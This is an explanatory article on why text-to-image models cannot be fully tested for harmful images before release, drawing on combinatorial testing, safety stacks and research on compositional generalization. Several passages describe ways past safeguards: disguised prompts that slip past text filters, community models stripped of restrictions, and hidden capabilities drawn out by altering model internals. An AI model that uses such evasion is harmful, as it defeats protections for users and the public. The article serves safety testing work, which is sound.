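# Why text-to-image models cannot be fully tested for harmful images before release

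## What is a text-to-image model, and what would it mean to test one before release?

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a picture from a prompt, which is a written description, sometimes with images attached. OpenAI builds one into ChatGPT, and Google offers a series called Nano Banana. Others, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen-Image, are open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters (the numbers set during training) and run them without the developer's checks. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using text-to-image models in the billions. Some of the pictures these models can make are illegal and others break the developer's own rules, so developers test a new model before releasing it.

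### From prompt to picture

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual length of that list as about ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. A text encoder, itself a neural network, then turns the tokens into lists of numbers. There are two main ways to generate a picture guided by those numbers.

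One is diffusion. During training, the software takes real pictures with captions and adds random noise to each in small steps, often about a thousand, until only something like television static remains. After *t* steps a picture *x*₀ has become

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

where *ε* is the noise and *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the steps go on. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the encoded caption, and learns to predict *ε*. To make a new picture, the software runs this backwards. It starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of what the network predicts to be noise, and repeats. Because the network receives the encoded prompt at every step, the static resolves into a picture that fits the prompt. Aboulalaâ adds a refinement that matters in practice: at each step the software runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty one,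 and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The picture then follows the prompt more closely, at some cost in variety.

The other way comes from language models, which write text by choosing one token after another. Pictures can have tokens too. As Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SSD*, describe it, an encoder lays a grid over a picture and replaces each cell with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A model that has trained on such grids can produce new ones, row by row. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on every token so far:

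*t*ᵢ ~ *p*(*t*ᵢ | prompt, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. Janus-Pro, one of the models in that paper, uses 576 tokens per picture.

OpenAI (2025), in an addendum to the GPT-4o system card, described a move from diffusion, which its DALL·E models used, to generating images token by token inside the language model, usually called native generation. Other systems combine the two methods. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) reports that in many recent systems, including Qwen-Image and Nano Banana, a language model interprets the prompt and passes its result to a diffusion model, which makes the final image. *MANZANO* (2025) also lists designs that put both processes inside a single network. Merging image generation with language models gives testers much more input to cover, because a prompt can now include uploaded photographs and everything said earlier in the conversation.

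### Why one prompt gives many pictures

Diffusion starts from random noise, and token-by-token generation samples each token at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Running the software again with the same prompt, seed and settings produces the same picture, but changing the seed produces a different one.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) measured how pictures differ from seed to seed. The researchers ran 22,512 prompts through two diffusion models, using the same 1,024 seeds for each prompt, and generated about 46 million pictures. The seed influenced the main object's position, size and apparent distance. Some seeds tended to give grey pictures, or pictures with a border, whatever the prompt. Given a picture, a classifier could identify its seed from the 1,024 with more than 99.9% accuracy. In a small experiment, the researchers changed the seed partway through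 generation and saw no visible effect, which suggests that the seed affects the picture almost entirely through the starting noise.

The study examined quality, style and layout but did not measure harmful content. However, where people stand in a scene and how much of them is visible can determine whether a picture is acceptable, so seeds probably affect harmfulness too. A tester who runs a prompt once sees only one of the many pictures it can produce. Developers know that these pictures vary. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) labels several of its showcase pictures "Best of 8" and a couple "Best of ~16". A model's output space is the set of all pictures it can produce, across all prompts and seeds.

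### The model and the product around it

Most people never use a bare model. They use a product, in which the developer has surrounded the model with filters and checks, known together as the safety stack. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the risks and safeguards of that system, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* between them describe these layers:

- The chat assistant can refuse to pass a request on to the image model.
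- A prompt classifier looks for text that asks for something against the rules.
- A blocklist stops prompts that contain particular words or names.
- Prompt rewriting alters the user's text before it reaches the image model, for instance by taking out the name of a public figure.
- An input check examines any images that the user attaches.
- An output check examines the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the policy.
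- Later monitoring looks for repeated misuse, and can end with the suspension of an account.

Other safeguards change the model itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists training-data filtering and several forms of further training separately from "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering".

This distinction determines what a test result applies to. People testing DALL·E 3 for OpenAI used it through both ChatGPT and the interface for programmers, and OpenAI warned that results could differ because the two had different safeguards. Prompt rewriting further complicates testing because the model doesn't receive the text the user typed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode in which the system can also add live web results, so part of the input comes from neither the user nor the tester. The developer of an open-weight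 model can test it with careful safeguards, but anyone who downloads it can run it without them.

### What counts as a harmful image

A violation is a generated image that breaks the developer's content policy or the law. Policies differ, but they cover the same main kinds of image. The table compares OpenAI's tests for ChatGPT Images 2.5, Google's policy for its Gemini models, and the scheme that Friedrich and colleagues used to label images in their research.

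| Kind of image | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Friedrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Sexual | Sexually explicit content | Sexual content; nudity |
| Violent | Violence and gore | No category of its own | Violence, harm or cruelty; animal cruelty |
| Hateful | Hate; extremism | Hate speech; harassment | Hate, humiliation, harassment |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | Promotion of suicide, under "dangerous content" | Self-harm |
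| Deception about real people | Fabricated or compromising depictions | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| Abuse of minors | Separate evaluations for risks around minors | Child sexual abuse material and exploitation | No category of its own |

Deception about real people has become a greater concern as generated images have become more lifelike. OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones, as the new risk of ChatGPT Images 2.5. Images of child sexual abuse are a separate case because the law restricts testing for them as well as the images themselves.

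Because of the gaps in the table, the same picture can violate one scheme and pass under another, so any claim that a model is free of violations applies only to a particular list. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a public competition to find failures in image models, deliberately kept its categories broad and let participants judge for themselves what was unsafe. It also counted stereotypes of social groups as a harm, which none of the three lists above explicitly includes.

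### Three routes to a harmful image

Some users ask for harmful images outright. In a product, the safety stack should refuse these requests, but a downloaded model may have nothing to block them. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers five open models, including community versions modified to get around content restrictions. People judged 1,500 of the models' images and found harmful content in 89.2% of cases where the prompt called for gore, 47.6% where it called for sexually explicit material, and 43.6% where it called for a harmful stereotype.

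Other users disguise a request for a forbidden picture in harmless-looking words, hoping it will get past a filter on the text. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 3 were vulnerable to this, and concluded that a check on the prompt needs other safeguards behind it.

Some users also get a harmful picture when they ask for something innocent. OpenAI reported that early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images, especially of women, from prompts such as a description of a person enjoying a picnic in a park. They also sometimes produced images of public figures whom the prompt hadn't named. OpenAI reported that by release, unintended suggestive images had fallen to 0.7% on a set of prompts it had assembled to provoke them.

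Quaye and colleagues call a prompt "implicitly adversarial" if it reads as safe but leads to an unsafe picture. The term covers both disguised requests and innocent ones. *DataPerf* (2022), which describes the same competition, separates the two by purpose, calling some prompts "ostensibly benign" and others "intentionally subversive". The distinction is sound, but a reader can't tell a prompt's purpose from its text, because someone hoping for a harmful picture can type the same sentence as someone who would be shocked by it.

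The routes also differ greatly in how often they end in a violation. Friedrich and colleagues trained several versions of one image model on collections in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe. They then gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. Across all the prompts, software classified between 16.6% and 26.4% of the pictures as unsafe, depending on the version. On the safe prompts alone, the figure was about 1% for every version. These were small research models without a safety stack, and some of that 1% may be classification errors. But at a rate of 1%, ten million innocent requests to a popular service would still produce a hundred thousand unsafe pictures.

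### The ideal test

The strongest assurance a developer could want is a test showing, before release, that for every prompt the product accepts and every seed, the image that reaches the user is acceptable. Accepted prompts include disguised requests that the product fails to catch. An open-weight model run without added safeguards accepts every prompt, so it would meet this standard only if it could not produce a violation at all.

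Developers and researchers measure something weaker, the violation rate. Friedrich and colleagues define it, in essence, as

*q* = Pr[*G*(*y*) = 1]

where *y* is a picture made from a prompt drawn at random from some chosen collection, and *G* is the judge, a program or person that gives 1 for an unsafe picture and 0 for a safe one. So *q* belongs to a model together with a way of choosing prompts and a judge. In their experiment, a change from safe to adversarial prompts took the same models from about 1% to roughly 20%. To meet the ideal, *q* would have to be zero for every possible way of choosing prompts, under a judge that never errs.

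Developers combine several methods to test a model before release. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI ran fixed sets of prompts, some taken from an early trial with users and the rest written by a language model, and used classifiers to score the images. Google reports automated and human evaluations during and after training, as well as evaluations by staff outside the development team. Both companies also use red-teaming, a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs that make a system fail. Red-teamers focus on inputs they expect to cause failures rather than a sample of ordinary use, and what they find depends a good deal on who is looking and for how long.

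OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its red-teaming of DALL·E 3 was "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment" of all the risks that text-to-image models might pose, or of whether the safeguards had dealt with them. The aim was to explore what the model could do, and OpenAI described its list of risk areas as illustrative. The newer system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 contains far more numbers, including results for nine policy areas and tests of statistical significance, but OpenAI still states that the findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the models and safeguards as they stood during the test.

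## How many combinations are there, and how few tests could cover them?

Developers test models with fixed sets of prompts. How much a set leaves out depends on how many possibilities there are. These can be the token strings a model could receive, the pixel grids it could produce, or the scenes people might describe.

### Counting tokens, pixels and scenes

Early versions of Stable Diffusion read prompts with a text encoder called CLIP, which has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. A prompt has 75 usable positions and any token can fill any of them, so the number of possible full-length strings is

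49,408^75 ≈ 10^352

For comparison, physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Newer systems, in which a language model reads the prompt, accept much longer text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the top of the range that Aboulalaâ gives, each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 100,000, so there would be 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, and many of the rest are paraphrases of one another, but a bare model produces an image for each.

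Pixels give a much bigger number. A 512 by 512 picture has 262,144 pixels, and 24-bit colour gives each pixel 2^24 possible values, or about 16.8 million. The number of different pictures is therefore

(2^24)^262,144 ≈ 10^1,890,000

Nearly all possible pictures of this size look like random noise. Their number is an upper limit on what any program could produce, but an image model can produce far fewer. The prompt and seed determine the picture, so a model cannot produce more pictures than there are prompt-seed pairs. With about 10^19 possible 64-bit seeds, early Stable Diffusion can produce at most about 10^371 pictures.

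Nobody could work through that many either, but the count also includes differences that no tester cares about. Two pictures that differ only in a slightly bluer sky deserve the same verdict. It makes more sense to count scenes. Suppose a tester describes a scene by four factors, where a factor is one respect in which prompts vary, with a list of possible values. Lists of 2,000 subjects, 500 actions, 500 settings and 100 styles give

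2,000 × 500 × 500 × 100 = 50 billion scenes

Generating each scene once would take about 1,585 years at one image a second. The lists allow only one subject per scene and leave out clothing, age, lighting and camera angle. Adding a second subject from the same list to each scene raises the total to 100 trillion.

Even very simple prompts produce millions of combinations. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a search for things that two versions of Stable Diffusion draw wrongly. Its prompts combine one object with at most two attributes, which gives about 7.36 million combinations. The researchers generated 25 images for each combination they tested, so testing every combination would have taken about 184 million images. They used a predictor to decide which combinations to try first.

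### Users, uploads and edits

At about 4 billion images a week, OpenAI's users generate 50 billion in about three months. The company reported that rate across ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its interface for programmers when it launched Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). It had reported more than 3 billion a week in September, in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

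Users ask for popular scenes again and again and leave most of the 50 billion untouched, but their use still dwarfs any test. Four billion images a week is about 6,600 a second, so a developer who generates a million test images before release has made only as many as OpenAI's users make in two and a half minutes.

The counts so far also assume that the input is text. ChatGPT users can upload photographs, draw a sketch for the model to follow, and place comments on the parts of a picture they want changed. A 512 by 512 upload can be any of 10^1,890,000 possible pixel grids, and any text can accompany it. Realistic photographs are a tiny fraction of those grids, but nobody has listed them the way one could list settings or styles.

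Editing over several turns multiplies the count again. If a user can choose among 1,000 edits at each turn, three turns give a billion possible sequences, and 50 billion starting scenes become 5 × 10^19 conversations. Order can also matter, because each edit works on the result of the one before. Images 2.6 also makes animated GIFs, which it generates as a set of frames that play in a loop, according to Mediasat, so a tester has to judge sequences as well as single pictures.

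### Why a huge input space doesn't rule out testing

A large input space does not by itself make software untestable. Ordinary software has enormous input spaces too, and people trust tested software in aircraft and hospitals. A word processor accepts more documents than Stable Diffusion accepts prompts. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each. The device has 10^20 combinations of settings, while most budgets allow a few hundred tests.

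To limit the number of tests, testers sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that they expect the program to treat alike, and test one or two members of each class. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example of code that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Pressure and volume might each take billions of values, but the code checks only whether pressure is below 10 and whether volume is above 300, so four tests cover everything it can do.

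The same idea works for pictures up to a point. The four lists above already consist of equivalence classes, since "beach" stands for thousands of ways to describe a beach. Anyone who writes a test set for an image model makes such groupings, even if unstated. A grouping is sound only if a correct result for one member means a correct result for the others. A programmer can often check that by finding the line of code that compares pressure with 10, but an image model has no such line. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, says ordinary testing methods are hard to carry over to neural networks largely because a network's decisions are implicit in its parameters. A tester who guesses that two prompts belong together can support that guess only with more tests.

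### Covering arrays

Equivalence classes shorten the list of values for each factor, but they don't reduce the number of ways to combine the factors. Software engineers handle this with combinatorial testing, which tests every combination of a few factors at a time instead of every full combination. A test set has *t*-way coverage if every combination of values of any *t* factors appears in at least one test, and such a set is called a covering array. Two-way coverage, the most common kind, is also called pairwise.

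A small case has three factors: a dog or a cat, a beach or a street, and a photograph or a drawing. These make eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can include every pair of options from different factors.

| Test | Subject | Setting | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | Beach | Photograph |
| 2 | Dog | Street | Drawing |
| 3 | Cat | Beach | Drawing |
| 4 | Cat | Street | Photograph |

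If the model goes wrong whenever it draws a cat on a beach, test 3 will reveal it. If it goes wrong only for a *photograph* of a cat on a beach, all four tests will pass.

This only halves the number of tests, but the saving grows quickly with the number of factors. The NIST guide describes a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline, that can each be on or off. The effects have 1,024 possible combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of any three effects. With 34 such switches, the number of combinations rises to about 17 billion, but 33 tests cover every three-way combination.

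The reason is that one test does many jobs at once. Say there are *k* factors with *v* values each. There are C(*k*, *t*) ways to choose *t* factors, and each choice has *v*^*t* combinations of values, so a covering array has to include C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t* combinations in all. But a single test sets a value for every factor, and so it covers C(*k*, *t*) of them. If no two tests ever overlapped, *v*^*t* tests would do. Some overlap is unavoidable, and the number of tests grows roughly as

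*v*^*t* × log *k*

The logarithm comes from calculating how many random tests are enough. A random test contains a particular combination with probability 1/*v*^*t*, so *N* random tests all miss it with probability of about e^(−*N*/*v*^*t*). There are at most (*kv*)^*t* combinations, so the expected number missed drops below one when *N* passes *v*^*t* × *t* × ln(*kv*), and some set of that size must then miss none. Arrays built by an algorithm are smaller than random sets. According to the NIST guide, for ten factors with four values each, 151 constructed tests cover all three-way combinations, while purely random selection needs more than 900.

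Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, adding values to each factor requires many more, and raising *t* requires the most, because each increase of one multiplies the number of tests by about *v*. For the device with 20 inputs, a tool mentioned in the 2004 paper covered all pairs with 180 tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that covering all four-way combinations might take 20,000.

### The worked example

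The factors in the scene count have lists of different lengths. In such cases, a covering array needs at least as many tests as the product of the lengths of its *t* longest lists (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*). For example, there are 2,000 × 500 = 1 million pairs of subject and action, and each test contains exactly one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 1 million tests.

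| Coverage of the 50 billion scenes | Minimum number of tests | Time at one image a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every value once | 2,000 | 33 minutes |
| All pairs | 1 million | 12 days |
| All triples | 500 million | 16 years |
| All four factors together | 50 billion | 1,585 years |

These are minimums, and they allow only one picture per prompt. But a large company can generate many images at once. A million is a small number for OpenAI, whose users make 500 million images in about 21 hours. A developer with that much computing power could generate enough images to cover all triples, but a person or a program would still have to judge every picture.

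The method also works well for longer descriptions. A second subject multiplies the number of scenes by 2,000, but raises the minimum number of tests for pairs only from 1 million to 4 million. Adding lighting or camera angle, with 50 values each, leaves that minimum unchanged, although a real array would grow a little. A factor with many values raises the minimum more. If a tester added 10,000 names of public figures, pairing each name with each of the 2,000 subjects would take at least 20 million tests.

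In ordinary software, some combinations are impossible, so testers can exclude them. One system in the paper by Qin and colleagues has 36 combinations, two of which break a rule about which network works with which browser. Nine tests cover all the remaining pairs. Testers can exclude few combinations for an image model, because people ask for scenes that make no sense and still get a picture.

### The evidence from ordinary software

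A pairwise array for the worked example would try about one scene in 50,000. That would be enough if every failure came from a single value or a pair of values, so whether it is enough in practice depends on how many factors real failures involve. NIST began studying this in 1999, and according to the guide, nobody had examined it before.

Researchers read reports of failures and counted how many conditions had to be true together to cause each one. For their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues did this with 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. They compared the results with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The NIST guide later added network security software to the comparison. The table gives the percentage of failures that tests of each strength could have triggered.

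| Factors involved | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in any of the five needed more than six factors. Among 3,045 reported vulnerabilities that let an attacker take a service offline, 93% needed only one condition and none needed more than three. The cause was similarly simple when the Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight. Its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, which caused a number conversion in the software to fail.

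NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Most failures come from one or two factors, and progressively fewer come from three or more. If no failure in a program involves more than *t* factors, *t*-way coverage is as effective as exhaustive testing. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, recommends four-way to six-way coverage for strong assurance, but adds that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

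The evidence is good, but it covers only failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. The medical study could use only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports lacked detail. Users rarely meet a failure that needs eight unusual conditions at once, and can't describe it when they do. In the guide, Kuhn and colleagues suggest that as testing and use remove the simple faults, those that remain may involve more factors. The results also vary widely between systems. Pairs were enough for 97% of the failures in medical devices, 62% of those in network security, and 53% of those in TCAS, a program into which researchers had deliberately put errors.

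The rule also has a plausible explanation that does not apply to neural networks. Programs make decisions at branches, where the code tests a condition and goes one way or the other. If few branches depend on many variables, few failures will either. In the guide's sample of 7,685 branching conditions from the software of two airplane models, 74% contain a single variable and 94% contain at most two. The match is loose, since most of the failures in the table involved more variables than a typical branch does. But it gives a reason to expect simple failures in written code, and no comparable reason exists for a network with billions of learned parameters.

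### What the method needs

A covering array combines only the factors that the tester lists, so the list has to be complete. A web server's factors can be taken from its settings page and manual, but someone has to make up the list for an image model, because there is no existing list of the ways a prompt can vary. A factor that the tester leaves out may stay fixed at one value in every test, or vary by accident. Lists also go out of date. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) points to a safety dataset for text models with 839 entries related to drugs, only one of which mentioned fentanyl, although it was by then the leading cause of drug deaths.

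Combinatorial testing relies on failures coming from few factors, because it gives no assurance about failures that need more than *t*. Whether harmful images meet this condition is a separate question. The 2004 paper adds that each factor should have a small number of separate values and that the program's behaviour should not depend on complex sequences of events. Conversations with many rounds of editing clearly break the last condition. NIST offers a variant for testing the order of events, the sequence covering array, but a tester would still have to reduce the possible edits to a short list.

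Finally, each test needs a clear pass or fail that comes out the same when someone repeats it. Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct the oracle problem. As the NIST guide notes, a thousand test inputs are of little help to a tester who can't determine what the output should be. For some programs, testers can just look for crashes, but an image model hardly ever crashes. It returns a picture, and somebody must decide whether the picture is a violation. The same prompt can also pass with one seed and fail with another. *FailureAtlas* replaced the single verdict with a proportion, generating 25 images per prompt and setting a threshold of 80% for success. That makes the verdict steadier but requires 25 times as many images. Fixing the seed would make the test repeatable, but a pass would then apply only to that seed.

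### Reduced tests of machine-learning systems

The best way to check a reduced test set is to run the full set too and see what the reduced one missed. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about photographs. For each of 1,500 questions, the researchers made five kinds of change to the photograph, such as blur, and five to the wording, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 altered photographs and 20 altered wordings per question, or 400 combinations. The researchers ran all of them, along with the originals, through four models and collected about 2.6 million answers.

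The researchers began with questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and with each of the 40 single changes. The model would therefore pass any test of these questions that varied one input at a time. The two strongest models, both from the Qwen family, got 26% and 29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination of changes. Only about one in 200 answers to the combined changes was wrong, but the errors were spread over many questions.

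Testing each question with the strongest version of every pair of changes took 25 tests. Of the questions that also passed these tests, 11% and 14% failed elsewhere among the 400. A model that coped with heavy blur did not always cope with light blur. Wan and Wang also tried covering arrays directly. They treated the type and strength of each change as four factors and built 64 different arrays, each covering all pairs in 25 tests. On average, an array found a failure in 53% and 57% of the questions that had one.

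| Choice of 25 tests | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than chance but worse than a simple rule of thumb, and the most useful guide was a record of where other models had failed. Wan and Wang explain that failures occurred at particular combinations of all four factors. In NIST's terms, many of them were not pairwise failures. Covering every three-way combination would have taken at least 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 of the 400 tests.

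The gap is mostly real. When the researchers reran every failure of the two Qwen models, all but about a tenth recurred, while fewer than 1% of a matching set of correct answers turned into failures. The reruns used settings intended to remove randomness, but evidently some remained. A manual review of 71 failures upheld 57 as genuine. The models were fairly small, and their failures were wrong answers, which are easier to define than harmful pictures.

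Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) report a more favourable result in *TESTIFAI*, which examined whether tests with one or two changes can predict the effect of three or four. They used five classification tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and pairs of questions with the same meaning. In the main experiment, each task had three kinds of change, each at six levels including "none", which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 conditions. All three changes were present in 125 of them.

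If changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracy for each one would predict the accuracy for a combination. A model that is right 90% of the time with one change, 80% with another and 70% with a third would be right about 50% of the time with all three. Changes often interact, so the researchers trained a small statistical model on the results for single changes and pairs, and used it to predict the rest. They then ran every condition to check. More than 90% of the predictions were within ten percentage points of the measured accuracy, and the average error over large groups of conditions was below 7%. The method needed 60–80% fewer runs than full testing. Errors were larger, up to 11 points, when all three changes were strong.

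The two studies seem to disagree, but they measured different things. Arif and colleagues predicted a model's average accuracy under each condition, while Wan and Wang looked for individual questions that would fail at least one test. In Wan and Wang's study, more than 99% of the combined tests passed, yet one question in four failed at least one of them. Low-order tests may therefore give a fair estimate of how often a system fails but be a poor way to certify that a particular request is safe. This evidence is discouraging for the ideal test, which would cover every prompt.

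Other research doesn't settle whether higher coverage means finding more failures. For ordinary software, Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects and found that sets covering more combinations of values tended to find more faults. For neural networks, Guo and colleagues list the link between coverage and the failures testers care about as an open problem, although they often mean coverage of a network's internal activity rather than its inputs. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, a 2018 paper by Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, uses covering arrays to choose traffic scenes for a simulated self-driving car. It notes that a fault may depend on more than *t* factors, which is why testers usually add other methods, such as random tests.

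No published study appears to have applied covering arrays to harmful image generation. *FailureAtlas* covers combinations of concepts in image models, but the failures it reports are ordinary drawing mistakes. Work on safety has so far concerned text. *RACC* (2026) proposes measuring how well a set of tests covers the safety concepts that a language model represents internally. Ugarte and colleagues have the closest design. They sort test prompts for language models by 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion, which makes 420 combinations. Pairwise coverage, which their tool offers as an option, would need at least 84. They reported that their tool found nearly twice as many unsafe answers as an existing fixed dataset with the same number of tests. This shows that a balanced set of tests can find more failures, but nobody ran the full space of prompts, so the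 number it missed is unknown. A developer could build the worked example's million-prompt array for images today, but nobody has published a measurement of what share of violations it would find.

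## Why can't testers check each concept separately?

Testing every value in the worked example once takes as few as 2,000 images, or about half an hour. But a model that draws each subject, action, setting and style acceptably may not draw their combinations acceptably. Often, its behaviour on a combination doesn't follow from its behaviour on the parts, and harmless parts can combine into a harmful picture.

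### Pictures of things the training data never showed

Compositional generalization is a model's ability to depict concept combinations that are absent from its training data. This ability accounts for much of an image model's value, since no collection of photographs contains every animal in every costume in every city. But it also means that a developer can't find out what a model will draw by looking through its training images.

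The ability to combine concepts in new ways is hard to prove for commercial models because their developers rarely publish the training data, so a combination that looks new may already be in it. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, avoided this problem by using a model trained on a known collection of photographs from Flickr. The model could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, although no picture in the collection showed one.

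Models are also better at combining some concepts than others. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for animals in unusual colours. It could recolour lizards and goldfish, but when asked for a coloured panda, it tended to change the background or lighting instead. A tester who had checked the colours and the panda separately would not have predicted this.

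### How the ability arises

Researchers mostly study small models and artificial pictures so that they know exactly what a model was trained on. Okawa and colleagues used pictures of a single shape, which could be a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, making eight kinds of picture. They trained the model on four: large red circles, and three kinds that each differed from a large red circle in one respect.

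The model first learned to draw the four kinds in its training data. Around the 20th pass through the data, it could also draw kinds that differed from one of those four in a single respect, such as small blue circles. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly could draw small blue triangles, which differ from every kind in the training data in at least two respects.

The researchers explain the suddenness by multiplication. To draw a small blue triangle, the model has to get the size, the colour and the shape right at once. Suppose that a model needs *n* separate abilities for a picture, and has a probability *p* of acquiring each one at any training step. After *t* steps, the probability that it has all of them is

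*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the model has a 63% chance of having any given ability after 100 steps and a 95% chance after 300. For a picture that needs five abilities, the chance of having them all rises from 10% to 78% over the same period. The formula also implies that the training time needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A test of an early version may therefore find no complicated combinations, and a moderate amount of further training can then add a great many at once.

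Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that a model can have an ability before ordinary prompts reveal it. They trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether it could draw small blue ones. In some of five training runs, plain requests worked almost every time after about 8,000 steps, but in others they never worked. Yet when the researchers adjusted numbers inside the network, or exaggerated the colour value in the input, every run produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. Similarly, in a test with photographs of celebrities, a plain request still didn't produce a woman in a hat after two million steps, but an internal adjustment did. A failed request is therefore weak evidence that a model can't draw something, especially if the model is open-weight and anyone can alter its internals.

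Both studies used toy data for most of their results, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models. Neither study explains where a new picture comes from, but *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) does so for one simple family of networks.

They began with a puzzle. A diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly could only copy. At each step, the ideal network would pull the noisy picture *x*ₜ towards every training picture *y*ᵢ, with a weight proportional to

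exp(−‖*x*ₜ − √*a*ₜ · *y*ᵢ‖² / 2(1 − *a*ₜ))

The double bars stand for the total difference over all pixels, and *a*ₜ is the same quantity as in the formula for adding noise. As the picture gets closer to one training picture, that training picture's weight grows and its pull gets stronger, until the process ends at an exact copy of it.

Real networks fall short of this ideal, which allows them to produce new pictures. In the networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied, each pixel's update depends only on a small surrounding patch, and the same rule applies across the picture. Each patch comes to resemble the training patch it is already closest to, and neighbouring regions can draw on different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic. In their simplest example, the training data is one all-black picture and one all-white picture, and the patches are three pixels by three. The process can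 produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of new pictures it can produce from these two therefore grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

Given the same starting noise, the theory predicted the individual pictures that trained networks produced with a median *r*² of around 0.95 (1 is a perfect match) for the best network on each of four datasets. The figure fell to 0.77 for a network with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Modern image models use attention. They also follow text prompts, which the theory leaves out.

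Later work has narrowed the claim. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard design produced new and fairly realistic faces. With one more layer that shrinks the picture, the network mostly copied its training photographs, and with one fewer it produced distorted faces. They conclude that the network's design and the data have to suit each other to produce new pictures, and that neither of the causes other researchers had proposed, small patches and the statistics of the data, is enough by itself.

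Bradley extended the patch theory to models that follow instructions. The models were trained on computer-made scenes with one to three objects and a label for each object's position. Depending on how the labels were written, models trained on the same pictures could draw up to seven objects or no more than three. Bradley found only partial signs of the same mechanism in SDXL, a widely used open model, and left open whether it explains large models.

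In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied which new combinations a model can draw. They trained small models on coloured shapes, using about 15,000 pictures each time. When each shape had appeared in two colours on average, the models drew new pairings of shape and colour correctly about 40% of the time. With six or more colours per shape, they drew every new pairing correctly. Adding more pictures of the same pairings did not consistently improve the results. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, likewise found that variety matters more than quantity for models that recognize pictures.

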